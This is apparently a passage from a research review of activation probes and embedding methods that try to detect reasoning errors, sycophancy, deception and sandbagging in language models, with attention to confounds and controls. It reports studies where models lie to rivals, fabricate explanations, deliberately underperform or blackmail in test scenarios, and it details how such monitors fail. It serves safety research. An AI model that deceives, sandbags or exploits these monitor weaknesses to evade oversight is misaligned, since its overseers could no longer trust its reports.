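To control for difficulty, they compared several attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts tended to score higher than right ones, but only 18 problems for Qwen2.5-3B had both kinds of attempt. They also generated 12 solutions to each problem and selected the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. The results suggest that difficulty explains much of the probe's success.

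| How the solution was selected | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Correct solution, if there was one | 88% | 91% |

A probe that detected faulty steps should have come much closer to the last row. Problem difficulty can't help a probe distinguish the 12 solutions, because they are all to the same problem. Steering against the error direction also changed accuracy only slightly, by −6 to +4 percentage points.

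Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated wrong solutions by how they failed. They stopped each solution at several points and had the model continue from there 4 to 16 times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates V_t, the chance of success after step t. They then defined the best chance from that point onwards:

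V*_t = the largest of V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T

where T is the last step. A solution becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V*_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose the chances after steps 0 to 4 are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.05 and 0. Then V* is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0, and step 3 ruined the solution. Step 2 didn't, because the chance of success was still 0.5 after it. If V* is already 0.1 or less before the first step, the problem is probably beyond the model. If V* never falls that low, another attempt could have succeeded from any of the points tested.

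The probes in this study were small transformer networks, not linear classifiers. One, trained to predict whether final answers were correct, had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly above the 0.77–0.78 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text. In Qwen3-8B, it rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as probably correct, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable. It was therefore worse at detecting the failures that a monitor for faulty steps would most need to catch.

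A second probe on the same activations, trained on the estimated chances of success, tended to rank the failures in the opposite order. In pairs of failed solutions where a single step had ruined one and the other had remained recoverable, the first probe gave the ruined one the better score 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The training labels probably explain much of this reversal, but the probes also differed in design.

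No single probe found the step that ruined a solution better than a rule that guessed its position from the solution's length. In Qwen3-4B, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels are too noisy because they are based on so few continuations. The activations may therefore still contain the information needed to find the step.

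Probes detect narrower errors more easily. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums detected arithmetic errors within GSM8K solutions with up to 85% accuracy. These anchors closely match the target error, unlike the trivia anchors, which came from questions rather than calculations and failed on GSM8K.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Probes for reasoning errors transfer much less well outside mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' maths probes scored only 0.54 and 0.55 on ARC, a set of school science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on ARC reached 0.69, so the maths probe missed a detectable signal. But for Qwen2.5-3B, the ARC probe scored only 0.54 on new questions, so there was little signal for a maths probe to detect.

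*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) made a broader comparison, using 25 reasoning tasks. It trained probes to tell apart states where the model's reasoning was recovering and states where it had failed. In both models tested, probes trained on one task did better than chance on the other for 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks. The next table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

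| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logical, temporal, spatial, causal or linguistic tasks | Tasks from the same five types | 0.62–0.75 |
| Arithmetic | The other five types | 0.55–0.60 |
| The other five types | Arithmetic | 0.55–0.63 |

This widespread but weak transfer resembles the mixed case in the earlier worked example. The shared component could represent that the reasoning is going badly, but it would produce the same scores if it represented uncertainty or difficulty.

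Error prediction can fail to transfer even between mathematics datasets. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked how a probe's score changed during a solution. These changes helped to predict errors in new categories of problem from the same dataset, but did not improve prediction when transferred between GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset in five Qwen and Llama models.

Similar content also affects transfer between other subjects. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), transfer between finance and medicine gave AUROCs of 0.80–0.96, but transfer to or from transport gave only 0.52–0.74. The paper suggests that the financial and medical questions share a structure based on rules and numbers. If the probes had detected a general direction for wrong answers, transfer should have depended less on this shared structure.

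*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe on medical questions to detect when a model lacked knowledge and should look something up. The probe seemed to transfer to law questions, where it raised accuracy from 28.5% to 42.2%. But most of that gain probably came from the extra information, since another lookup method reached 40.0% without the probe. The probe's clearer benefit was halving the number of searches.

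### Persona vectors and fabricated explanations

If fabrication shares a direction with other bad behaviour, separately built directions for fabrication and for those behaviours should overlap. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method for finding these vectors needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of replies.

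The anchors come from instructions to play a part, so the vectors can share features of acting. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke persona vectors down into simpler features. A feature for "elaborate philosophical/dramatic prose" was among the ten closest matches for both the evil and hallucination vectors. Any overlap between these two vectors may therefore come partly from the theatrical style of both characters rather than from their badness.

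Each trait also covers several kinds of behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the evil persona rarely attacked people for challenging it or justified harm with moral ideals, and the sycophantic persona rarely offered emotional validation. Vectors built from the personas' replies may therefore miss some forms of each trait.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used persona vectors to study fabricated explanations. They asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a false thought into the model's written reasoning. One extreme thought was to avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans, and a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. In Qwen3-8B, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to 8% with extreme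 thoughts and to 14% with plausible ones.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the inserted thought in only 1% of extreme cases and 14% of plausible ones. Models often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

To see what these explanations had in common, Hao and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's activations with vectors for three traits. The table gives the strongest correlation for any of the 50 list questions.

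| Trait vector | Extreme thoughts | Plausible thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Evil | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Dishonesty | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sycophancy also scored highest on most individual questions when Hao and colleagues averaged activations over the whole explanation. They conclude that the model uses representations of pleasing people when it fabricates.

The correlations don't establish this, because the analysis has no comparison with honest explanations. Any reply to "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" has to address an implied complaint, and an honest apology might match the sycophancy vector just as well. A 14% disclosure rate across 5,000 plausible cases gives about 700 honest explanations that could have been used for the comparison.

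Dishonesty also has the weakest match, which is odd because the explanations are untrue. The dishonesty vector may be imprecise, for example because it captures the manner of a character playing a liar, or the model may fabricate without representing its explanation as a lie. Either would make the vector a poor detector of fabricated explanations.

The choice of vectors also limits the evidence about a shared direction. Hao and colleagues started with nine traits and kept three that were roughly independent. This selection makes the traits easier to tell apart, but favours vectors without a large shared component.

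Imprecise vectors therefore explain the results at least as well as an overlap between sycophancy and fabrication. A better test would vary honesty and tone separately, using warm and curt versions of both true and fabricated explanations. The overlap would be real if the sycophancy vector scored fabricated explanations higher regardless of tone, but the vector would be detecting politeness if it scored warm explanations higher regardless of whether they were true.

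## Probes that read wording or situation instead of behaviour

A probe can use any feature that differs between two groups of anchors, including but not limited to tone. Researchers often produce bad behaviour by instructing a model, so one group may contain a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) that distinguishes it from the other. The groups may also come from datasets with different topics, lengths and styles, or describe different situations.

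### Anchors that fit two labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated the problem with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals.

| User | Secret value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
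| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the last two columns are identical. A probe trained on these conversations to detect the secret value might therefore learn the expected answer instead, and its anchors could not reveal the mistake. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in conversations with rivals. The expected answer there is always the opposite of the secret value, so the same probe scored 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the secret value on the same activations, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

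The second probe had about twice as many anchors, which could account for some of the gain. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may detect a copy of that value rather than anything like a belief. Aliasing does not always reverse a probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

Aliasing could explain some earlier failures of deception probes, though Jayabahu doesn't claim that it does. For example, the fabrication probe that scored 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge may have learned from anchors in which the honest reply was also the expected one.

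Retraining a probe for every prompt can make scores differ between prompts even when what the model represents hasn't changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt and trained a new ally-only probe for each. With rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas one fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on every variant. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

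Aliasing also occurs when each label's examples come from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (inferring the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they removed the part of the activations they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance, at about 33.5%.

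The paper concludes that the probe had detected only the format. However, all the deductive questions came from one benchmark, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third. Removing information about the benchmark would therefore also remove information about the type of reasoning, even if the model represented it clearly. A better design would use several benchmarks for each type and test the probe on one not used to train it.

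### Harmful requests and harmful-looking requests

Probes for harmful requests offer some of the clearest evidence that wording matters. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate requests in harmful benchmarks from requests in ordinary datasets. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples, but a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

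The probes often failed on new benchmarks. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B with the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another benchmark, HarmBench, possibly because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while many HarmBench requests are commands, like those in the harmless training data.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless versions. The table gives the probes' accuracy on requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The correct label is "harmful" in the first column and "harmless" in the other two.

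| Model | Original | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless requests that kept the original structure but far fewer of the rephrased ones, so they must have relied heavily on sentence patterns. Individual words also mattered, since the probes flagged 40–80% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

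These results describe what the probes learned from their anchors. They don't show that the models fail to represent harm, because the anchors never required a probe to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with the same structure.

Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, using the difference of means between harmful and ordinary requests. The AUROC was already about 0.9 when training had barely begun and the model could not have understood the requests. Even an untrained network passes on information about which words a text contains, and this was apparently enough to tell the two kinds of request apart.

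They then had a language model rewrite the test requests with different vocabulary and the same meaning. AUROCs at the early checkpoints fell to about 0.6–0.8, but those at the end of training were again high. The finished model's directions therefore detect more than shared vocabulary. However, the two datasets still differ in structure, which could explain part of the later scores.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, deleting the most predictive words reduced AUROCs for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that something in the remaining text caused harmless requests to usually score as more malicious than malicious ones. The proposed remedy is to train on pairs of malicious and harmless requests that share their vocabulary.

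### How to announce a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for it by comparing prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that resemble ordinary use, but there are many ways to word both. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each, put the same tasks in all of them, and formed all 36 pairs.

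Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from the same tasks but different wordings averaged 0.37. Adding tasks would therefore do little to make the direction more general, but adding ways of announcing a test might. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, which resembles the earlier worked example with a weak shared component and a stronger specific one.

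The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of tests. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test data.

The standard test data are also confounded, because the examples of evaluation are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the examples of ordinary use are real requests. Noël found that a classifier given only word counts could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used four datasets in a two-by-two design to partly separate a prompt's purpose from its format. Its probes responded mainly to the structured format of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form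 prompts.

### Deleting the evidence

Deleting a cue tests more directly whether a probe depends on it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) after filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or written reasoning that mentioned it. Researchers already filter out such text when they evaluate monitors that read only a model's output, because otherwise the monitor could simply repeat what the text says. The probes' AUROC fell by up to 38 points, which suggests that many published probe scores would be lower with the same filtering.

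Filtering is harder to interpret for probes than for monitors that read text. If researchers delete an instruction to sandbag and rerun the model, they also remove what causes the model to sandbag. If they keep the instruction and only exclude its tokens from the probe, the activations at later tokens still contain information about the instruction.

The study also used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour in order to study it. These models showed the behaviour without mentioning it, so there were no mentions to filter out.

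| Behaviour | AUROC, unfiltered text | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

For sandbagging, the probe's performance fell to chance. This is consistent with the probe having relied on text, but the special training may also have changed how the model represents sandbagging. Training a new probe on the model organism's own activations would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe succeeded, it would show that the activations still contained information about sandbagging that the original anchors had missed.

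Deleting a passage also shortens the text and can make it read oddly, which may lower a probe's score even if the passage was irrelevant. The standard control is to delete a random passage of the same length. Suppose a sandbagging probe's AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.55 without the line "Answer these questions wrongly", but only to 0.94 without a random line of the same length. Nearly all of the first drop is due to the instruction's content. If both deletions had lowered the AUROC to 0.55, the probe might just be sensitive to damaged text.

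### The situation and the action

A probe that does not depend on wording can still respond to the situation a model is in rather than to what the model does. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether activations could be used to predict harmful text or actions before the model produced them. They tried three methods, each on a different family of models, and none did so reliably.

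The first was a direction that perfectly separated a Qwen coding model from a further-trained version of it (AUROC 1.000). But its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 conversations checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe passage that the researchers had started. A direction that distinguishes two versions of a model may capture only a general effect of the extra training, like the drift that Hunter and colleagues found, and such an effect need not change with each action.

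The second method probed Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of unsafe passages that the researchers had written for the model to continue. The activations predicted the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model did next had an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, a probe trained on one subject area did no better than this guess in another.

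The third study used emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The vectors were meaningful as descriptions of emotion, but steering with directions for unrelated subjects such as cats, weather and sports also had effects. This weakened the case that emotion in particular drove the model's choices.

Fomin and colleagues also compared two prompts that began identically, and found that the activations were indistinguishable up to the first difference. This must be true of any model that processes text from left to right, because activations at a token depend only on the text so far. It also limits how early a probe can detect a failure. If a model commits blackmail in half of its attempts at the same scenario, the activations before the answer begins, and so the probe's score, are the same in every attempt. At that point a probe can at best estimate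 how likely the behaviour is. Only activations from the answer itself can show whether it occurs in a particular attempt.

### Evidence of more than text

Other probes do detect information that simple text classifiers miss. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify what a request requires of a model, such as a particular source of information or an effect on the outside world. It tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The table shows how often each method got every part of the classification right. The probe results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

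| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short phrases | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On ordinary requests, the probe beat the best text classifier by only 8 points. When the wording was misleading, the lead grew to about 22 points, but the probe's accuracy fell by a third. The probe seems to have used both the wording and something beyond it.

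The strongest counterexample comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model to have different hidden goals, and both copies then denied having a goal that only one of them had. A probe separated the lying copy's activations from the truthful copy's with an AUROC of 0.995, although the researchers had removed the written reasoning and the remaining transcripts had the same structure. A classifier that saw only the denials would have had no basis for telling the lie from the truth.

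This probe was a small transformer that combined activations from several layers and many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a single direction would be enough. The probe may also have been detecting familiarity with the goal, because only the lying copy had been trained on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues could test this with a third copy that had learned about the goal without adopting it. If the probe also gave high scores to that copy's honest denials, it would be detecting familiarity.

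The training data may matter as much as the probe's design. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and controlled for the length of the text and the number of messages. For almost all the models they probed, other models had written all of these conversations. Where a source included lies written by the probed model, they added examples that model hadn't written, so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a clue.

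About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply to this question is true.

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Yes" | Honest |
| True | "No" | Lie |
| False | "Yes" | Lie |
| False | "No" | Honest |

As with Bhandari and colleagues' balanced labels, neither part predicts the label by itself. The same principle applies to other cues. Deception probes sometimes flag harmless fiction, probably because their honest anchors contain only plain facts and their dishonest ones contain untrue statements. Adding stories to the honest group would stop invention from being a reliable clue, but the probes might still flag other harmless text that the group lacks, such as code or sentences containing "not".

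### What the standard controls test

The simplest control is to shuffle the anchors' labels, compute a new direction and test it on the real task, usually many times. The scores show how well a probe can do by chance, including any gain from choosing the best of many layers. When Noël applied this control to a published evaluation-awareness probe, the shuffled directions' scores were 70–116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. The two classes of test data differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent, as with the random directions in the sleeper agents.

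*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a stricter version for probes that label individual words. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech, from 45 possible labels, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word received a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The paper defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

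| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language, in which a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. For sycophancy, a similar control could give each topic a random label and test the probe on new conversations about the same topics.

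A probe can be highly selective without detecting the target property. A flattery probe that only detected superlatives would be highly selective, because superlatives predict the real labels and not the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. Shuffled labels and control tasks test whether a probe has found anything, but they don't show which of the three explanations is right.

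Text-only classifiers do test the third explanation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal state only to the extent that it beats the best classifier based on the prompt's words, length, subject and similar features. This standard is sensible, but the comparison slightly favours the probe because it uses the probe's best layer. Baez and colleagues found that word frequencies alone detected sycophantic replies with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below their probes. Two classifiers can succeed for different reasons, so a small gap doesn't prove that a probe uses wording. Activations also represent the situation better than word counts do, so a probe that beats a text-only classifier by a wide margin could still rely on the situation.

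Researchers can also change how they divide the data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data, so that a probe couldn't benefit from having seen a near-duplicate. It also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth. Success on the fifth would show that a probe had learned more than the surface features specific to each training type, though all five types could still share a surface cue.

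| Control | What a good result makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck | Any consistent difference between the groups |
| Control task | Memorised words or topics | Any cue that predicts the real labels |
| Text-only classifier | Reliance on simple features of the text | The situation, or subtler wording |
| Length-matched deletion | Reliance on the deleted passage | Cues elsewhere in the text |
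| Held-out problems or error types | Memorised templates | A cue common to all of them |

None of these controls separates the specific explanation from the general one. A probe that detects only flattery and a probe that detects any bad answer would both score near 1.0 with the real labels when tested on flattering and candid reviews of the same weak poems. Both would also beat a word-count classifier and keep working after superlatives were deleted. Flattery and badness always coincide in these reviews, as the secret value and the expected answer did in Jayabahu's conversations with allies.

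As in the game, the remedy is to add examples where the two labels disagree. A researcher could insert an invented quotation from the poem into each candid review and leave the flattering ones unchanged. The flattery probe should still separate the two groups, but the other probe should give the candid reviews much worse scores than before and might no longer separate the groups.

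## Small studies with anchor texts and sentence embeddings

Building probes requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give for their most capable models. Smaller studies need only the text of the model's answers, a handful of anchor texts, and sentence embeddings from a separate model.

### Scoring answers by their resemblance to anchors

This method also uses the difference of means, but with embeddings instead of activations. The researcher embeds a few good and bad anchor texts, subtracts the average bad embedding from the average good one, and projects the embedding of each new answer onto the difference.

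Researchers usually rescale embeddings to length 1, which makes the dot product of two embeddings their cosine similarity. The score is the answer's average similarity to the good anchors minus its average similarity to the bad ones. Suppose a review of a poem has similarities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.40 to three candid reviews and 0.55, 0.49 and 0.46 to three flattering ones. The averages are 0.40 and 0.50, so the score is −0.10 and the review counts as flattering. Any resemblance between the answer and an anchor affects the score, including a shared subject.

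A sentence embedding depends only on the text that the encoder receives. If one model truthfully denies having a hidden goal and another lies in the same words, the two denials have identical embeddings. Hollinsworth and colleagues, however, could use activations to tell such denials apart. "Yes, that's right" also has the same embedding whether the user was right or wrong, unless the researcher embeds the question as well.

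An embedding study therefore can't show whether the model that wrote an answer was unsure, noticed its own mistake or represented the answer as bad. If flattery and fabrication both fall at the bad end of one direction, the result reflects the texts and the encoder. Embeddings are still useful as a text-only baseline for probes, like the word-frequency baseline that nearly matched Baez and colleagues' sycophancy probes.

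### What embeddings can and can't detect

No published study appears to use sentence embeddings to compare matched with generic anchors for sycophancy, fabrication or reasoning errors. The closest, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), used only good anchors. Marín subtracted each question's embedding from its answer's embedding, averaged the results over correct answers and measured how closely new answers followed this average direction. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from hallucinated answers.

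| Source of the correct answers | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogues | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogues | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Transfer between datasets averaged 0.50. Marín suggests that the directions captured how a model writes when someone asks it to fabricate, and that this style differs between datasets.

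Marín then collected 142 questions about finance, medicine and law, each with a correct answer written by Claude and a false one written by a person, such as the claim that haemoglobin regulates body temperature. A single direction from HaluEval separated the correct answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, while a smaller encoder reached only 0.80. Marín concludes that invented content is detectable across subjects because it differs in meaning from any plausible answer. But the direction may have separated Claude's writing from human writing instead. Having both Claude and people write correct and false answers would remove this confound.

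Marín argues that embeddings cannot detect false details in otherwise appropriate answers, because an encoder places texts with similar vocabulary and subjects close together whether or not they are true. For example, a claim that US deposit insurance covers $500,000 will have nearly the same embedding as one with the correct figure. Marín supports this with an AUROC of 0.478 on TruthfulQA, but that result comes from the angle between question and answer. The direction in the table reached 0.76 on the same dataset, perhaps by detecting how the dataset's writers phrased true answers. Marín's argument is still plausible for answers that differ only in a number or a name.

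Embeddings represent a general contrast between good and bad, which researchers studied before language models existed. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales between opposites. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) explains that much of the variation in such ratings reflects evaluation (good or bad), which was the leading factor, along with potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

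*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) repeated the test with 301 words and 28 scales. It projected the words' vectors from three Gemma models onto directions between opposite words. This is much like anchor scoring with single words as anchors. Evaluation was the first principal component in both the human ratings and the models, and good–bad was the scale most closely associated with it in all three models. The choice of scales affects this result, since including many near-synonyms of "good" and "bad" makes evaluation more prominent.

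*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared English, Polish and French embeddings and found that valence was the emotional dimension most similar across the languages.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) found similar evidence for whole sentences. It used the first principal component of OpenAI embeddings to judge which of two situations people would find more pleasant. The method was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a language model that other researchers had trained for the task.

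These studies mostly measure valence, so generic good and bad anchors will probably miss flattery. To find a direction for quality, a researcher has to write anchors in which careless work sounds as pleasant as careful work.

### A valence axis from nine stories

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests anchor texts on a model's activations, using only nine stories of one or two sentences, each about a different emotional state. In the joy story, someone receives an unexpected acceptance letter, and in the disgust story, someone finds mouldy leftovers in the fridge. A language model paraphrased each story 50 times. Radwan and colleagues averaged Qwen3-4B's activations for each emotion and took the first principal component of the nine averages.

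They then used this axis to separate positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The table compares the axis with a sentence-embedding baseline and with classifiers trained on labelled reviews.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nine-story axis, one paraphrase per story | 0.740 |
| Nine-story axis, 50 paraphrases per story | 0.832 |
| Similarity to example texts, using sentence embeddings | 0.793 |
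| Classifier trained on 10 labelled reviews | 0.680 |
| Classifier trained on 100 labelled reviews | 0.878 |
| Classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews | 0.837 or 0.951 |

The paper's main text reports 0.837 for the last classifier and argues from this that the axis matches supervised training, but an appendix reports 0.951. The appendix figure is more consistent with the score of 0.878 from only 100 labels. It implies that a classifier trained on slightly fewer than 100 labelled reviews would match the nine-story axis, which is still impressive for an axis built without any reviews. When Radwan and colleagues replaced the stories' main words with invented ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.52, so the axis depended on the stories' meaning rather than their sentence structure.

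A classifier trained on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.909, and one trained without the axis had an AUROC of 0.907. Most of the information about sentiment must therefore also be available in other directions. Erasing a single evaluative direction from a flattery probe's training data could change its score just as little, even if the probe depended heavily on valence.

Radwan and colleagues also applied their method to 20 other concepts, with nine stories for each. On average, an axis separated the two ends of its own concept with an AUROC of 0.97 and those of other concepts with an AUROC of 0.83. This directly compares matched and mismatched anchors, although not for failures of a model. The researchers counted each score in its better orientation, so an AUROC of 0.17 became 0.83, which makes the 0.83 average weaker evidence for a shared direction than it seems. The figures also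 can't show whether an axis keeps the same sign from one concept to the next, as a general good–bad direction should. What the concepts share doesn't look evaluative either, because the axis for complexity, which has no obvious good end, still averaged 0.78 on other concepts. The stories may share features of how one language model writes contrasting texts.

Anchor texts can also differ from the behaviour they are meant to represent. An axis built from generated stories about toxicity scored only 0.59 on real toxic comments, possibly because the model that wrote the stories made them too mild.

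Kim and Han built most of their directions from real data, with 100 pairs of examples each, but some of the pairs differed in much more than the target behaviour. For toxicity, they contrasted toxic comments with news articles, so the AUROCs of 0.99–1.00 in four model families could come entirely from the difference between comments and news. For sycophancy, the AUROC was 1.00 in those four families but 0.79 in Gemma.

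Probes can detect tone before the model has done much processing. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained a sentiment probe on Gemma-3-1B that was 100% accurate on new examples before the first layer had processed the text. At that point, each token's vector contains no information about the words around it. A flattery probe that succeeds this early is probably detecting complimentary words.

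### Two small experiments on activations

Small studies of activations face many of the same problems as embedding studies. A hobbyist wrote 50 pairs of prompts to test whether probes can detect social pressure in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Both prompts in a pair asked about the same decision or claim, but one added that a teacher, a relative or the community approved of it. The probes were 80–97% accurate in GPT-2 and 70–97% accurate in Pythia, depending on the layer.

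With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50% at most layers of Pythia but reached 80% at one. The test had only about 15 prompts, so 80% means 12 correct answers. Random guessing would get at least 12 right 1.8% of the time. The chance of this happening in at least one of Pythia's 12 layers would be about 19% if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the actual chance is somewhat lower.

The experiment also included decoys that mentioned an authority figure who expressed no opinion, such as an uncle who had become a doctor. In the later layers, the probe classified 46–54% of these as pressure. A good probe would have flagged almost none of them, because they contain no pressure. This rate suggests that the probe relied partly on the mention of an authority or on some other difference between the decoys and the ordinary neutral prompts. The experimenter considered the rate reassuring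 because it was close to chance.

Even a perfect score would have shown only that the probe detects pressure in the prompt, since the labels didn't depend on whether the model gave in. GPT-2 often responded to both versions with repetitive filler. A general direction may also be harder to find in early models. In Radwan and colleagues' study, the valence axis of a larger Pythia model correlated at only 0.28 with people's ratings of emotional videos, compared with at least 0.93 for the six Qwen3 models.

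Another small experiment tested whether probes transfer between three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception datasets: role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The experimenter trained a probe on each dataset in each of five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

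The probes trained on role-play scored 0.157–0.273 on deliberate underperformance in all five models, and the test sets were large enough to rule out chance. An average near 0.5, which suggests unrelated directions, hides these consistent reversals. A simple explanation could be format, because the role-play data is free-form dialogue and the underperformance data is multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the underperformance data, which suggests that this data contains an easy clue.

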